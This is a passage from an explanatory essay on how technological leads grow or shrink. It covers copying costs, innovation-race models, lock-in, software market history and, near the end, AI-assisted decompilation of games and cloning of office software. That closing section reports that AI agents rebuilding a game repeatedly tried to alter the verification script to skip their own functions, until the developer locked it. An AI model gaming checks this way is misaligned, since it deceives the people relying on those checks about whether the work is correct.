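By 1994 secrecy had become much more important. Cohen and colleagues compared the two surveys using only larger firms in 33 industries that both covered. For new products, secrecy was not among the top two methods in any of these industries in 1983, but it was in 24 of them in 1994. The number of industries with patents in the top two also rose, from 7 to 12. Firms had become more worried that a patent would show competitors how an invention worked, and one chemical company executive asked whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away".

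The questions differed, so their wording could explain part of the change. However, laboratories in Japan answered the 1994 survey's questions at about the same time and rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods. If firms were keeping more to themselves, diffusion should have slowed, which fits the slowdown that Akcigit and Ates inferred for the American economy since the 1980s. But the 1994 survey measured how firms protected their inventions, not whether copying had slowed.

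### Why copying takes work

The know-how that made some of Mansfield's products so expensive to copy was largely tacit. An imitator can take a product apart to see what it consists of, but can't see the temperatures, the order of the steps or the small fixes that make a factory run well. Managers in the 1983 survey accordingly rated taking a rival's product apart as a better way to learn about products (4.8) than about processes (4.1).

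They rated a firm's own independent research as the best way to learn what a rival had done, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why in two papers, published in 1989 and 1990. They argued that research produces inventions but also produces people who can understand other firms' inventions, an ability they called absorptive capacity. Mansfield had similarly noticed that firms that spent heavily on research were quick to adopt technology from elsewhere, and that the same was true of countries.

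Absorptive capacity makes the diffusion rate, d, in the catch-up equation depend partly on the follower's own research, so a follower that gives up research to rely on copying may soon be unable to copy. If the follower in the base example halves its own growth rate, f, from 0.4 to 0.2 and diffusion stays the same, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 1.65 to 1.9. If diffusion also halves, because the follower now understands less of what it sees, the ratio rises to 3.8.

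The third obstacle is a shortage of complementary assets, which can hurt the leader as well as the follower. Teece's best-known case is EMI's loss of the CAT scanner market. The scanner was complicated enough that hospitals needed training, support and regular servicing, and EMI, a diversified company that also sold records and films, had no American organisation to provide them. General Electric already sold X-ray equipment to hospitals and had the salespeople and engineers in place. It developed a competitive scanner before EMI could build the organisation it lacked.

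If General Electric had invented the scanner, the same assets would have protected it, because a small rival that copied the machine perfectly would still have had nobody to install and repair it.

### Rivals who help each other

Some firms make copying easier by advising their competitors. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces. Ten of the 11 routinely exchanged proprietary know-how with other mills, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone he had met at a conference. Some mills trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

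The engineers' unwritten rule was to give help that was useful but not vital to their own firm's position, and to give it to people who could return the favour. Nobody kept a tally, and mistakes happened. For several years one mill was the only one able to roll a particular shape of steel, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. (Minimills spent about $284 to make a ton of ordinary wire rod in 1981.) The mill's production staff then explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department and ended its advantage.

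Quanex, the one firm that refused to trade, said it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disputed this. It also regarded itself as a maker of speciality steel and said secrecy was normal in that business. Nucor and Chaparral, the two mills with major development programmes of their own, did trade but tried to keep some control over their innovations. Von Hippel relied on the firms' own accounts of their behaviour. In less systematic interviews, he found that trading was common in aerospace but rare among makers of powdered metals, so the minimills were not typical of all industry.

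Large electronics firms had a more formal version of the same arrangement. Cohen and colleagues found that these firms often took out patents to have something to bargain with, and then licensed them to each other. A newcomer without patents had little to offer in return for a licence.

Exchange of this kind keeps firms of similar ability close together, but it does little for a firm that is far behind, because the leader has no reason to share what it knows with a firm that has nothing useful to tell it in return. Diffusion would then weaken as the gap widens, as in the logistic form of the catch-up equation, where a follower that falls too far behind never catches up.

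### From one product to a series

Mansfield and Levin both asked about one innovation at a time. When a leader keeps innovating, a follower's delay in copying one product can hold up its work on the next. The table first covers a leader that needs four years to develop each product, and a follower that starts copying each one once it is on sale and the previous copy is finished. It compares copies that take 70 percent as long as the original, Mansfield's average, with copies that take 120 percent as long. The last row adds a leader whose products are research tools, each of which halves the time needed to develop the next.

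| Case | Leader launches products 1 to 4 in year | Follower finishes its copies in year |
|---|---|---|
| Copying takes 70% as long | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 2.8, 6.8, 10.8, 14.8 |
| Copying takes 120% as long | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 4.8, 9.6, 14.4, 19.2 |
| Copying takes 70% as long, and each product halves the next development time | 0, 2, 3, 3.5 | 2.8, 4.2, 4.9, 5.25 |

In the first case, the follower is always 2.8 years late and never more than one product behind. In the second, its delay grows from 4.8 years to 7.2 years. Some of Mansfield's 48 products took longer to copy than to invent, but he does not report any firm facing a series of them.

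In the third case, the leader's lead in time shrinks while its lead in capability grows. The follower's delay falls from 2.8 years on the first product to 1.75 on the fourth, yet in year 3.5 the leader has four products and the follower has one. If copying a product takes 70 percent as long as developing it, the follower stays within one product of the leader only if each product cuts the development time of the next by no more than 30 percent.

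Most of the innovations in these studies were products such as new plastics or drugs, which do not usually help their makers invent the next one much faster. Electronics is a partial exception, since engineers use computers to design better computers, but neither Mansfield nor Levin measured this effect. Their figures are good evidence that a lead in an ordinary manufactured product lasts a few years at most, but they do not test the third case.

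A follower in that position could try to skip products 2 and 3 and copy product 4 directly. It would need enough absorptive capacity to understand a product three steps beyond its own, and would have to build that product without the tools the leader had used.

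## Economic models of innovation races, 1962 to 2005

The catch-up equation takes as given how much research the leader and the follower do. From the 1960s, economists built models of how much research each would choose to do. In these models, a lead tends to grow if the leader has more to gain from the next invention, and to shrink or change hands if the follower has more to gain.

### Who gains more from the next invention

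Suppose one company has a monopoly on a product that costs $10 to make. Nobody would pay $20 for it, and every dollar off that price brings in another million buyers. The company does best by charging $15, which brings 5 million sales and a profit of $25 million. If a new process cut the cost to $6, the company would charge $13, sell 7 million and earn $49 million, a gain of $24 million.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist's gain from an invention with what an inventor could earn from a competitive industry. In a competitive version of the example, producers sell 10 million units at their cost of $10 each. An inventor with a patent on the new process can charge them the full saving of $4 a unit as a royalty and earn $40 million. The inventor had no earlier profit to lose, whereas the monopolist's new profit replaces its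 old one, which economists later called the replacement effect. The competitive industry also makes more units than the monopolist, so the total saving is larger.

Arrow proved that the monopolist has less incentive to innovate than the inventor, however large the saving. If the process cut the cost to zero, the inventor would earn $100 million and the monopolist would gain $75 million. In that case, the $25 million difference equals the monopolist's old profit.

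This seems to favour followers, but Arrow assumed that no other firm could enter the monopolist's market. He considered a temporary monopoly that new inventions could challenge to be closer to the competitive case. Most technological leaders are in that position. His comparison also ignored copying, although he argued elsewhere in the paper that firms partly reveal information by using it in production and that employees carry it from firm to firm.

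Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) let a challenger compete with the monopolist for the patent. In their model, as Gilbert (2006) describes it in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, the firm that spends more on research is certain to win the patent. In the example, a challenger with the patent would sell at just under $10 and earn about $40 million. The monopolist could not match that price without a loss, so it would earn nothing. The challenger will therefore spend up to $40 million on research. The monopolist will spend up to $49 million, because it earns that much if it wins and nothing if it loses. So the monopolist wins, although it has only about $9 million left after paying for research. It is willing to spend more than the challenger because competition between them would lower prices and reduce their total profit.

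Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, objected that this result depends on a ban on selling patents. If firms can sell them, the more efficient researcher wins the race. In the example, a challenger that won could sell the patent to the monopolist for between $40 million and $49 million. The monopoly would survive, but the leader would be buying its technology from a follower.

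### How uncertainty changes the result

Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) by making discovery uncertain. She showed that the incumbent then invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. Her proof covers drastic innovations, improvements so large that the old technology no longer limits what the winner can charge. She argued that the result extends to some smaller innovations.

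A simplified version of her argument uses the numbers above. Each firm chooses its chance of discovering the $6 process. A 10 percent chance costs $0.5 million, a 20 percent chance $2 million and a 40 percent chance $8 million, so doubling the chance always quadruples the cost. If both firms succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. When each firm makes its best choice given the other's, the monopolist chooses a 24 percent chance and the challenger chooses 35 percent.

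| Assumption | Monopolist | Inventor or challenger | Who tries harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenger can enter (Arrow) | Gains $24 million | Gains $40 million | The inventor |
| The higher spender wins for certain (Gilbert and Newbery) | Spends up to $49 million | Spends up to $40 million | The monopolist |
| Discovery is uncertain (Reinganum, simplified) | Chooses a 24% chance | Chooses a 35% chance | The challenger |

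In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the monopolist loses its business if it does not win the patent. When discovery is uncertain and the monopolist does not succeed, the most likely outcome is that nobody does. The monopolist then keeps its old profit of $25 million, so the replacement effect applies again.

Uncertainty sometimes favours the monopolist. If the new process cuts the cost only to $9 and research costs a fifth as much as before, the monopolist chooses a 45 percent chance of success and the challenger 39 percent. The monopolist has to defend itself because the challenger is fairly likely to succeed, while the challenger would earn little from such a small improvement. Gilbert similarly reports that one can easily construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as a potential entrant when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one.

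Reinganum extended her model in 1985 to a series of drastic innovations, each of which wipes out the profits from the previous one. In this model, the current leader always invests less than each challenger, so the leadership keeps changing hands. Neither she nor Gilbert and Newbery included copying of the winner in their models, so their disagreement is about whether a follower would overtake the leader through its own research. Evidence from actual industries has not settled this question. Gilbert found that empirical studies rarely accounted for the conditions that decide the outcome in theory, though the studies gave little support to the idea that monopoly encourages new products.

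### When a small head start is enough

A lead can also grow because the follower gives up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied races in which a firm gets better at research as it gains experience. The prize would pay for one firm's research but not for two. If both firms stayed in from the start, both would expect to lose money, so one has to quit.

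In their simplest model, a firm that would start even a day after its rival never enters the race. Both firms work at the same fixed pace, so the leader would always have more experience and would be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does. From then on the leader would never quit, so the follower would have to. The follower foresees this and doesn't spend the money to start, even though discovery depends partly on luck and its chance of winning might have been almost as good as the leader's.

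The follower stays in the race only if it has some way of getting ahead of the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. For example, if the patent requires a preliminary invention and the follower can make it first by luck, the follower becomes the favourite and the former leader may drop out.

Secrecy can also give a follower a chance to catch up. In one model, each firm learns what the other has done only after a delay. In each period a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step, the follower can take two and finish at the same moment, and a coin toss decides the winner. If the leader takes two steps, it wins outright.

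In equilibrium, both firms randomize their moves. If the leader always took one step, the follower would always take two, and if the follower always quit, the leader would have no reason to take two. The leader takes two steps 70 percent of the time, and the follower quits 80 percent of the time. The follower gets the patent in only 3 percent of such races. A follower two or more steps behind always quits.

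The sooner the leader can see what its rival is doing, the smaller the lead that makes the follower give up. If the leader could watch its rival continuously, any lead would be enough. So information about rivals' plans can help a follower start copying early, but it can also help a leader see a challenge coming and respond in time.

Followers give up so easily in these models partly because almost all the rewards go to the winner. The imitators in Mansfield's studies could presumably still profit from coming second, and a follower that can do so has no reason to quit just because it can't win.

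A leader may also slow down. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003), in which a firm's chance of success depends on its past research as well as its current spending. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can cut its spending and still have a good chance of making the next discovery. If extra knowledge brings diminishing returns, the follower always spends more than the leader. If it brings increasing returns, the follower outspends the leader only once it knows enough to have a realistic chance of success.

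### Innovation one step at a time

Firms usually keep competing after one of them wins a patent race. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, modelled industries in which two firms keep innovating indefinitely. In their model, a follower must catch up with the leader before it can try to get ahead. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, simplified the model and compared it with British data.

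In the simplified version, the two firms are either level or one step apart. If the leader took another step, the follower would automatically learn the leader's previous technology, so the lead would still be one step. The leader therefore does no research while it is ahead.

The leader earns profit P and the follower earns nothing. When the firms are level, each earns s × P, where s ranges from zero if they undercut each other on price to one half if they collude fully. A level firm that takes a step ahead raises its profit from s × P to P, a gain of (1 − s) × P. A follower that draws level gains only s × P. Fierce competition thus gives level firms a strong reason to get ahead but a follower little reason to catch up, since drawing level would lead to a price war.

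A follower can also draw level by free copying, which succeeds at an average rate of h times a year. Research at a rate of n steps a year costs n²/2. If firms value future profits as much as present ones, they choose these rates:

level firm's research rate = √(h² + 2(1 − s)P) − h

follower's research rate = √(h² + L² + 2P) − h − L

L is the level firm's research rate. The table shows what happens as copying gets easier when P = 0.5 and s = 0.25.

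| Rate of free copying (h) | Level firm's research rate | Follower's research rate | Share of time one firm is ahead | Advances in the best technology per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 79% | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 36% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 7% | 0.23 |

Easier copying reduces everyone's research. Level firms have less reason to get ahead because a lead won't last, and followers can wait to copy the leader. But copying also keeps the firms level more of the time, and level firms are the ones that advance the best technology. In this example, moderate copying therefore speeds up progress, while heavy copying slows it down. Aghion, Harris and colleagues found the same in their fuller model, except that when competition is close to its maximum, even a little copying can slow growth. Copying narrows the average gap in every row of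 the table, but in the last row the follower stays close to the leader partly because the best technology is hardly advancing.

The simplified model limits the lead to one step, so it cannot show whether a leader would break away. The fuller model allows a lead of any size but assumes that one successful innovation brings the follower level, however far behind it is. If each step is small and the two firms' products differ enough for both to earn something, the follower does more research the further behind it falls, because one success would close a larger gap. If the products are identical, the leader takes all the profit and the follower does almost no research. The follower then depends on free copying to catch up, and if copying is also difficult, the firms are almost never level.

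### Evidence from British industry

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested the simplified model using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 companies in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by how small profit margins were.

Innovation followed an inverted U, highest in industries with margins of around 5 percent, close to the median, and lower where competition was weaker or fiercer. Because innovation may itself affect competition, for example by driving out weaker firms, the researchers used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, in a much smaller sample, the curve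 had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

They also found that more competitive industries had wider productivity gaps between the best firm and the rest. When an industry's margins fell by one percentage point, the average firm's shortfall from the best firm grew by about 0.9 points. This is the opposite of what one would expect if competition mainly drove the weakest firms out of business. In the model, fierce competition widens the gap because it makes firms that are level with their rivals try harder to get ahead and makes followers less eager to catch up. The gaps are in productivity among listed companies, and they can have causes other than technology. Still, they are a reason to doubt that strong competition by itself keeps rivals close together.

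### Learning by doing

Producers often get better at making something by making it. A leader that sells more gains experience faster, so its costs fall further and it can sell still more. This could widen a lead indefinitely if all the experience stayed inside the firm.

In a 1994 paper on memory chips, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured how much firms learned from their own production and how much from their rivals' production. They used quarterly data on individual firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. On average, costs fell by about 20 percent each time a firm's accumulated experience doubled. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as it did from a rival making one more. It learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

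A spillover of one third greatly limits the lead. For example, if one firm had made 8 million chips and another 1 million, and each learned only from its own production, the leader's experience would have doubled three more times than the follower's, and its costs would be 49 percent lower. If each firm instead learns a third as much from a rival's chip as from its own, the leader has the equivalent of 8.3 million chips' experience and the follower 3.7 million, so the leader's costs are only 23 percent lower. However many chips the leader makes, its experience can never exceed three times the follower's, so its cost advantage from learning cannot exceed 30 percent.

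A 30 percent advantage could still bankrupt a follower in a market where products are nearly identical. But experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, so a follower had a chance to start again every few years. The danger is greater in industries where experience carries over between generations.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

A technology can also become more attractive because other people use it. Users find faults, manufacturers improve the design and more people learn how to repair it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this could make an early lead permanent. In his simplest example, two technologies compete for a series of identical users, and each technology's value to the next user depends on how many people have already adopted it:

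| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Value of technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

The first user chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. This makes A slightly better for the second user, who also chooses it, as does everyone after that. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 34 if people had chosen it from the start. Arthur called this outcome lock-in.

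He also considered users with different tastes who arrive in random order. Suppose half of them would get 5 more from A than from B if nobody else had adopted either, and the other half would get 5 more from B. Each adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first people choose according to taste. But if chance puts A more than 50 users ahead, even those who prefer B will choose A, and B gains no more users. Eventually one technology takes the whole market, and nobody can predict which. If adopters added no value, the two would end up with roughly equal shares.

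Nobody owns either technology in these examples. If a company owned B in the first example, it could pay early users to choose it. It would have to pay the first user 6 and each later user slightly less, until B had 20 adopters and attracted users without payments. This would cost 63 in total, or about 435 if the company waited until A had 100 adopters. A rich follower can therefore break a lock-in, but the cost rises the longer it waits.

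Lock-in can increase a leader's number of users even when a follower has better technology, so the leader might keep the market. This effect is particularly strong in software markets.

### Which assumptions widen the gap

| Change in the assumptions | Direction in which it moves the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation gets easier | Narrower | Followers catch up without doing their own research, although level firms also do less |
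| Each step gets bigger | Wider at first, but the lead changes hands more easily if discovery is uncertain | A large step puts the winner far ahead, but an incumbent has old profits to lose and so less reason to take the next one |
| More learning stays in the firm | Wider | The firm that produces most also learns most |
| Leapfrogging becomes possible | Narrower, or reversed | A follower that can get in front has a reason to stay in the race |
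| The higher spender becomes surer of winning | Wider, or the same leader for longer | An incumbent can protect its profits by outspending any challenger |
| A technology's value rises with its number of users | Wider in users, though not necessarily in capability | New users choose what others have already chosen |

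## Software, 1979 to 2026: cheap to copy, yet often dominated by a few firms

Duplicating a finished program costs almost nothing. The imitators Mansfield studied had to build a factory before they could sell their version of a rival's plastic, but in 1983 anyone with a disk drive could duplicate a spreadsheet program. If the cost of copying were the only thing protecting leaders, software would have the shortest leads of any industry. Some software leaders did lose their markets within a few years, but others have kept theirs for decades.

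Copying a program's code costs nearly nothing, but copyright usually forbids it. Copying its function means writing new code that does the same work, which until recently took a team of programmers months or years. To take over its market position, a follower also has to win over its users, who have files saved in the original program, habits learned from it and colleagues who use it.

### Three spreadsheets

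VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale for the Apple II in 1979 and sold about 700,000 copies in six years. Its inventors, Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston, did not patent it because a lawyer advised them that a software patent would probably fail. Mitch Kapor, who had written add-on programs for VisiCalc and worked for its publisher, founded Lotus and launched a rival, 1-2-3, in January 1983.

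Lotus copied the grid of cells and formulas but none of the code. It wrote 1-2-3 specifically for the new IBM personal computer, which made the program faster than VisiCalc. It also added charts and supplied a utility for converting VisiCalc files, so customers could keep their old work. Lotus had sales of $53 million in 1983 and overtook VisiCalc. In 1985 it bought Bricklin and Frankston's company and stopped selling their program.

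Microsoft then overtook Lotus in much the same way. Its Excel spreadsheet, released for the Macintosh in 1985 and for Windows in 1987, could open and save Lotus files. Lotus kept its lead while most customers used text-only screens, but in the early 1990s they moved to Windows, which had graphics and a mouse. Lotus had no Windows version until 1991. Microsoft owned Windows and sold Excel in a bundle with its word processor, and by the mid-1990s Excel had most of the market.

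Both followers had a working rival product within five years, and both took the lead when customers were switching to a new kind of computer. This resembles the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, in which experience with an old technology helps little with the next. Microsoft also controlled the new technology that customers were moving to, an advantage the model leaves out.

### Why users stay

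A program has a network effect if it is more useful to each user when other people use it too. For example, a spreadsheet is more useful if your accountant can open it. A switching cost is what a user loses by changing programs, even if nobody else uses either one.

Suppose an office of 50 people pays $250 a head each year for a program, and a free rival does the same job. Switching would save $12,500 a year in fees. But if each person loses 20 hours, at $40 an hour, to converting files and learning new commands, switching would also cost $40,000, which would take more than three years to recover. A rival with identical menus might cut the loss to 5 hours each, and the office would recover the cost in less than ten months.

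Borland's spreadsheet Quattro Pro could reproduce all 469 of Lotus's menu commands. Lotus sued in 1990, and an appeals court ruled in Borland's favour in 1995. By then Borland had sold the program to another company, so the right to copy the commands was of little use to it.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Chris Kemerer (1996) estimated how much these advantages were worth, using spreadsheet prices from 1987 to 1992. A program with 1 percent more existing users sold for about 0.75 percent more, and programs with Lotus-style menus sold for 46 percent more than others. Part of the first effect may reflect quality, since better programs attract more users and also sell for more, but the premium for Lotus-style menus is harder to explain by quality.

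### Linux replaced Unix, but Bing did not replace Google

The same copy can succeed in one market and fail in another, as Linux did. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began Linux in 1991 as a free replacement for Unix, the operating system developed at AT&T. He and other volunteers copied how Unix interacted with programs, without using AT&T's code, so Unix software could run on Linux with few changes. None of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used Linux in 1997, but all of them have since November 2017.

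Supercomputer owners often write their own programs, so they gave up little by switching to Linux, and they avoided paying licence fees on thousands of processors. IBM also helped, even though it sold its own Unix. It promised to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001, since it could profit from the computers and services sold with it. On desktop computers, however, Linux had only about 4 percent of users in 2024. Most desktop users wanted programs written for Windows, which a copy of Unix could not run.

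Google's search engine is harder to copy because much of it never leaves the company. When Microsoft launched a competitor, Bing, in 2009, Google handled about 80 percent of American searches. By 2020 its share was nearly 90 percent. In an antitrust ruling in August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. He also found that records of what users search for and click on help a search engine improve its results, and that Google had far more of these records than its rivals.

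Microsoft had the money and engineers to copy the function of a search engine, but it could not copy Google's click records or its default placement on other companies' phones. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing had about 80 percent of searches, far higher than its share elsewhere. That figure overstates the power of defaults, because people who dislike Bing may also avoid Edge. In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with competitors.

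### When copying speeds up innovation

Bessen and Maskin (1999) argued in *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* that copying could encourage research in software, because each advance builds on the last and different firms try different approaches. Economists usually worry that copying discourages research.

The model has two firms. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million, and each attempt to make it costs $20 million and has a 60 percent chance of success. If both firms try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent. A firm that nobody copies collects the full $100 million. If copying is free, competition lowers prices and each firm gets only $35 million, whichever firm made the invention.

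With a single invention, patents encourage research. If firms can copy freely, a firm that waits for its rival to invent expects 0.6 × 35 = $21 million without spending anything. If it also did research, it would expect only 0.84 × 35 − 20 = $9.4 million, so it waits. A patent removes the option of waiting to copy, so both firms try to invent.

Now suppose each success makes another invention possible, a failure ends the series, and only firms that sell the current version can work on the next. A second firm's research then makes all the later inventions more likely as well. Under free copying, each firm expects about $59 million if both do research, compared with $52.5 million if it only copies, so both do research. If q is the chance of success in each round, the expected number of advances is q/(1 − q).

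With patents, the winner can decide whether to let its rival into the market. It expects $200 million if it refuses and about $188 million if it sells the rival a licence at the highest price the rival would pay. It therefore refuses, and only one firm carries on.

| | Free copying | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| A single invention | One firm tries, 60% chance of success | Two firms try, 84% chance of success |
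| A series, after the first invention | Two firms try, 5.25 further advances expected | One firm tries, 1.5 further advances expected |

Firms may even be better off when rivals copy them. If each advance in the series is worth $300 million instead of $100 million, a firm expects $400 million on its own and $426 million with a competitor that copies it.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumption that one failure ends the series. If firms could try again after a failure, a second firm would speed up progress by 40 percent, since 84 is 1.4 times 60, rather than multiply the number of advances by 3.5. The model explains why a leader might want followers but, like the simplified step-by-step model, cannot show whether a leader would pull far ahead of its rivals.

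Bessen and Maskin used a change in American law to test their argument. Before the 1980s, patents rarely covered the ideas in a program, though copyright prevented rivals from duplicating its code. Court decisions in the early 1980s extended patents to many of those ideas, and the number of software patents issued each year rose to about 7,000 in 1995. If stronger protection encourages research, the firms that took out these patents should have spent a larger share of their sales on research.

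Research spending relative to sales levelled off in the late 1980s, and fell compared with manufacturing as a whole, both among the ten companies with the most software patents and in two broader samples of the computer industry. Bessen and Maskin checked small and new firms separately, in case the troubles of the big mainframe makers were hiding an increase elsewhere, but found none.

This is reasonable evidence against the claim that patents greatly increased software research, but weaker evidence that they reduced it. The top ten included Ford, General Electric and Eastman Kodak, which spent most of their research money on areas other than software. Microsoft ranked 24th, with 39 software patents to IBM's 503. Software firms had taken few patent disputes to court by then, so any harm from patents might not yet have appeared.

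Bessen and Maskin found broader support in records of 23 major products, from the zipper to the transistor. Firms made about 0.4 innovations a year while a product had a single producer and about 0.6 while competitors were entering and shortly afterwards. Each competitor had a small effect, with one extra innovation for every 30 to 40 new firms.

### The gap between the best firms and the rest

In the 1999 model, copying keeps followers in the market. But after about 2000, economists began to find signs that the best firms were pulling away from the rest. In *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016) used company accounts from OECD countries, most of which are rich, to compare the most productive 5 percent of firms in each industry with all the others. They found that between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by 2.8 percent a year among the best manufacturers and 0.6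 percent among the rest. In services, the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 percent.

Over those twelve years, the ratio between the best firms and the rest rose by about 30 percent in manufacturing and 46 percent in services. The lead also grew when measured in time, since the ordinary manufacturer took a year to make the progress that the best ones made in under three months.

The top 5 percent are not the same firms every year, so these figures don't show that particular companies pulled far ahead of their rivals. Measured productivity can also rise when a firm charges more without working any better. In a 2019 version of the study, Andrews and colleagues adjusted for profit margins and for the amount of capital each firm used, and the gap remained. It was widest in information and communication services, and firms below the top were catching up more slowly than before.

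The gap may have grown because the best methods have become harder to copy, or because weaker competition has removed the pressure to copy them. *The Best versus the Rest* found some support for the second explanation, since the gap grew much more in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. Either cause would appear as slower diffusion in the catch-up equation, but better competition policy would help more if the cause is weak competition.

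Akcigit and Ates, who also inferred slower diffusion from a model of the American economy, reported that after 2000 the firms with the most patents took out a growing share of new ones. They also reported changes in the patents that suggest leaders were using them to block competitors. Hiring may also spread knowledge less than it used to. Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag (2023) found that inventors increasingly worked for large, established firms. Those who joined such a firm earned 12.6 percent more than those who joined a young one, but their inventive output was 6 to 11 percent lower.

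James Bessen, who had argued with Maskin that copying promotes innovation, later offered an explanation based on software that companies write for themselves. Walmart, for example, built systems that track sales in every shop and reorder goods automatically. Competitors could see Walmart's full shelves but could not buy the software. In *The New Goliaths* (2022), Bessen estimates that American companies were spending more than $200 billion a year on in-house software by 2019.

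He and three colleagues had also studied how often an industry's largest firms lose their positions. Such losses became more common from 1970 until about 2000 and then much less common, especially where the largest firms had invested heavily in software. The study doesn't prove that software caused the change, because a firm with a secure position can also better afford to invest. But the finding fits the earlier model, in which copying helps only if rivals can take part in the current market. Walmart's competitors, for example, can't buy its system, study it and develop the next version.

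Not everyone accepts that diffusion has slowed. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors (2023) argued that information technology made it cheaper for efficient firms to expand into more markets. In their model, the best firms grow and rivals innovate less because they expect to face a strong competitor in any market they enter, even though nothing has become harder to copy. *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, went further. It argued that a wider productivity gap can be beneficial and has not reduced innovation. It was replying to EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), which had repeated Akcigit and Ates's case.

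Bessen's account seems the most convincing for industries that depend on large computer systems, partly because it explains why the gap is widest in information services. It is less clear whether the gap is still growing. The best-known figures end in 2013, and one of the trends that accompanied the gap's growth may have reversed. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start businesses in 2019 and about 5.5 million in 2023. Most of these businesses will never employ anyone, so the increase is weak evidence about whether followers are catching up with the best firms.

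### What AI has done to the cost of copying

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that customers receive. Rebuilding source code from machine code, called decompilation, used to be extremely slow. Volunteers spent more than six years decompiling the 2001 Nintendo game Super Smash Bros. Melee and finished in 2026 with some help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled*.

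The developer Maurice Heumann used AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to rebuild most of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 in about three months. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that he put the cost at about €1,200 in subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 at the per-use prices companies pay. The agents reproduced 99 percent of the game's functions, the small units that make up a program, and 83 percent matched the original byte for byte.

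The first month's work was useless because the agents wrote readable code that did the wrong things, and a second agent assigned to review it let the mistakes through. Heumann then obtained the compiler that the game's makers had used and wrote a script to compile each rebuilt function and check whether it matched the original. The agents repeatedly tried to change the script to skip their functions, so he had to lock it. With the check in place, even cheap models that had produced very bad code became useful.

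Copying is much easier than inventing when the copy can be checked exactly against the original. An agent can try a function a thousand times without anyone reading the results, and a failed attempt does no harm if a later one matches. The copier also needs little tacit know-how, because a finished program contains every instruction the computer will follow. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) compares the original program to an answer key. It also notes that many recent successes completed work that volunteers had been doing for five or six years, so AI accounts for only part of the time saved.

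Copies of office software are harder to check. In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a free set of programs modelled on Adobe's Photoshop and other products, and soon added versions of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. He used Claude Opus 5.5 to write the programs in a different programming language, and said he based them on public specifications and how the originals behaved. Because the new code can't match the original byte for byte, someone has to use the programs to find the differences.

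The clones mostly worked but were unreliable. Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* found that the Photoshop copy had almost identical menus and could do nearly everything the reviewer needed. However, the reviewer could not open Photoshop's own files in it, and other users reported that it deleted images. Watson's *Photoshop und Co. mit KI geklont*, which may have tested a different version, opened those files without trouble but found file export rudimentary.

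Mint's *Adobe, Microsoft… who's next?* compares Thomas's few months of work with the $4.3 billion Adobe spent on research and development in its last financial year. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because Adobe was developing new features while Thomas was reproducing some of the old ones. Still, his project suggests that a very small team can now copy much of what a large program does in months.

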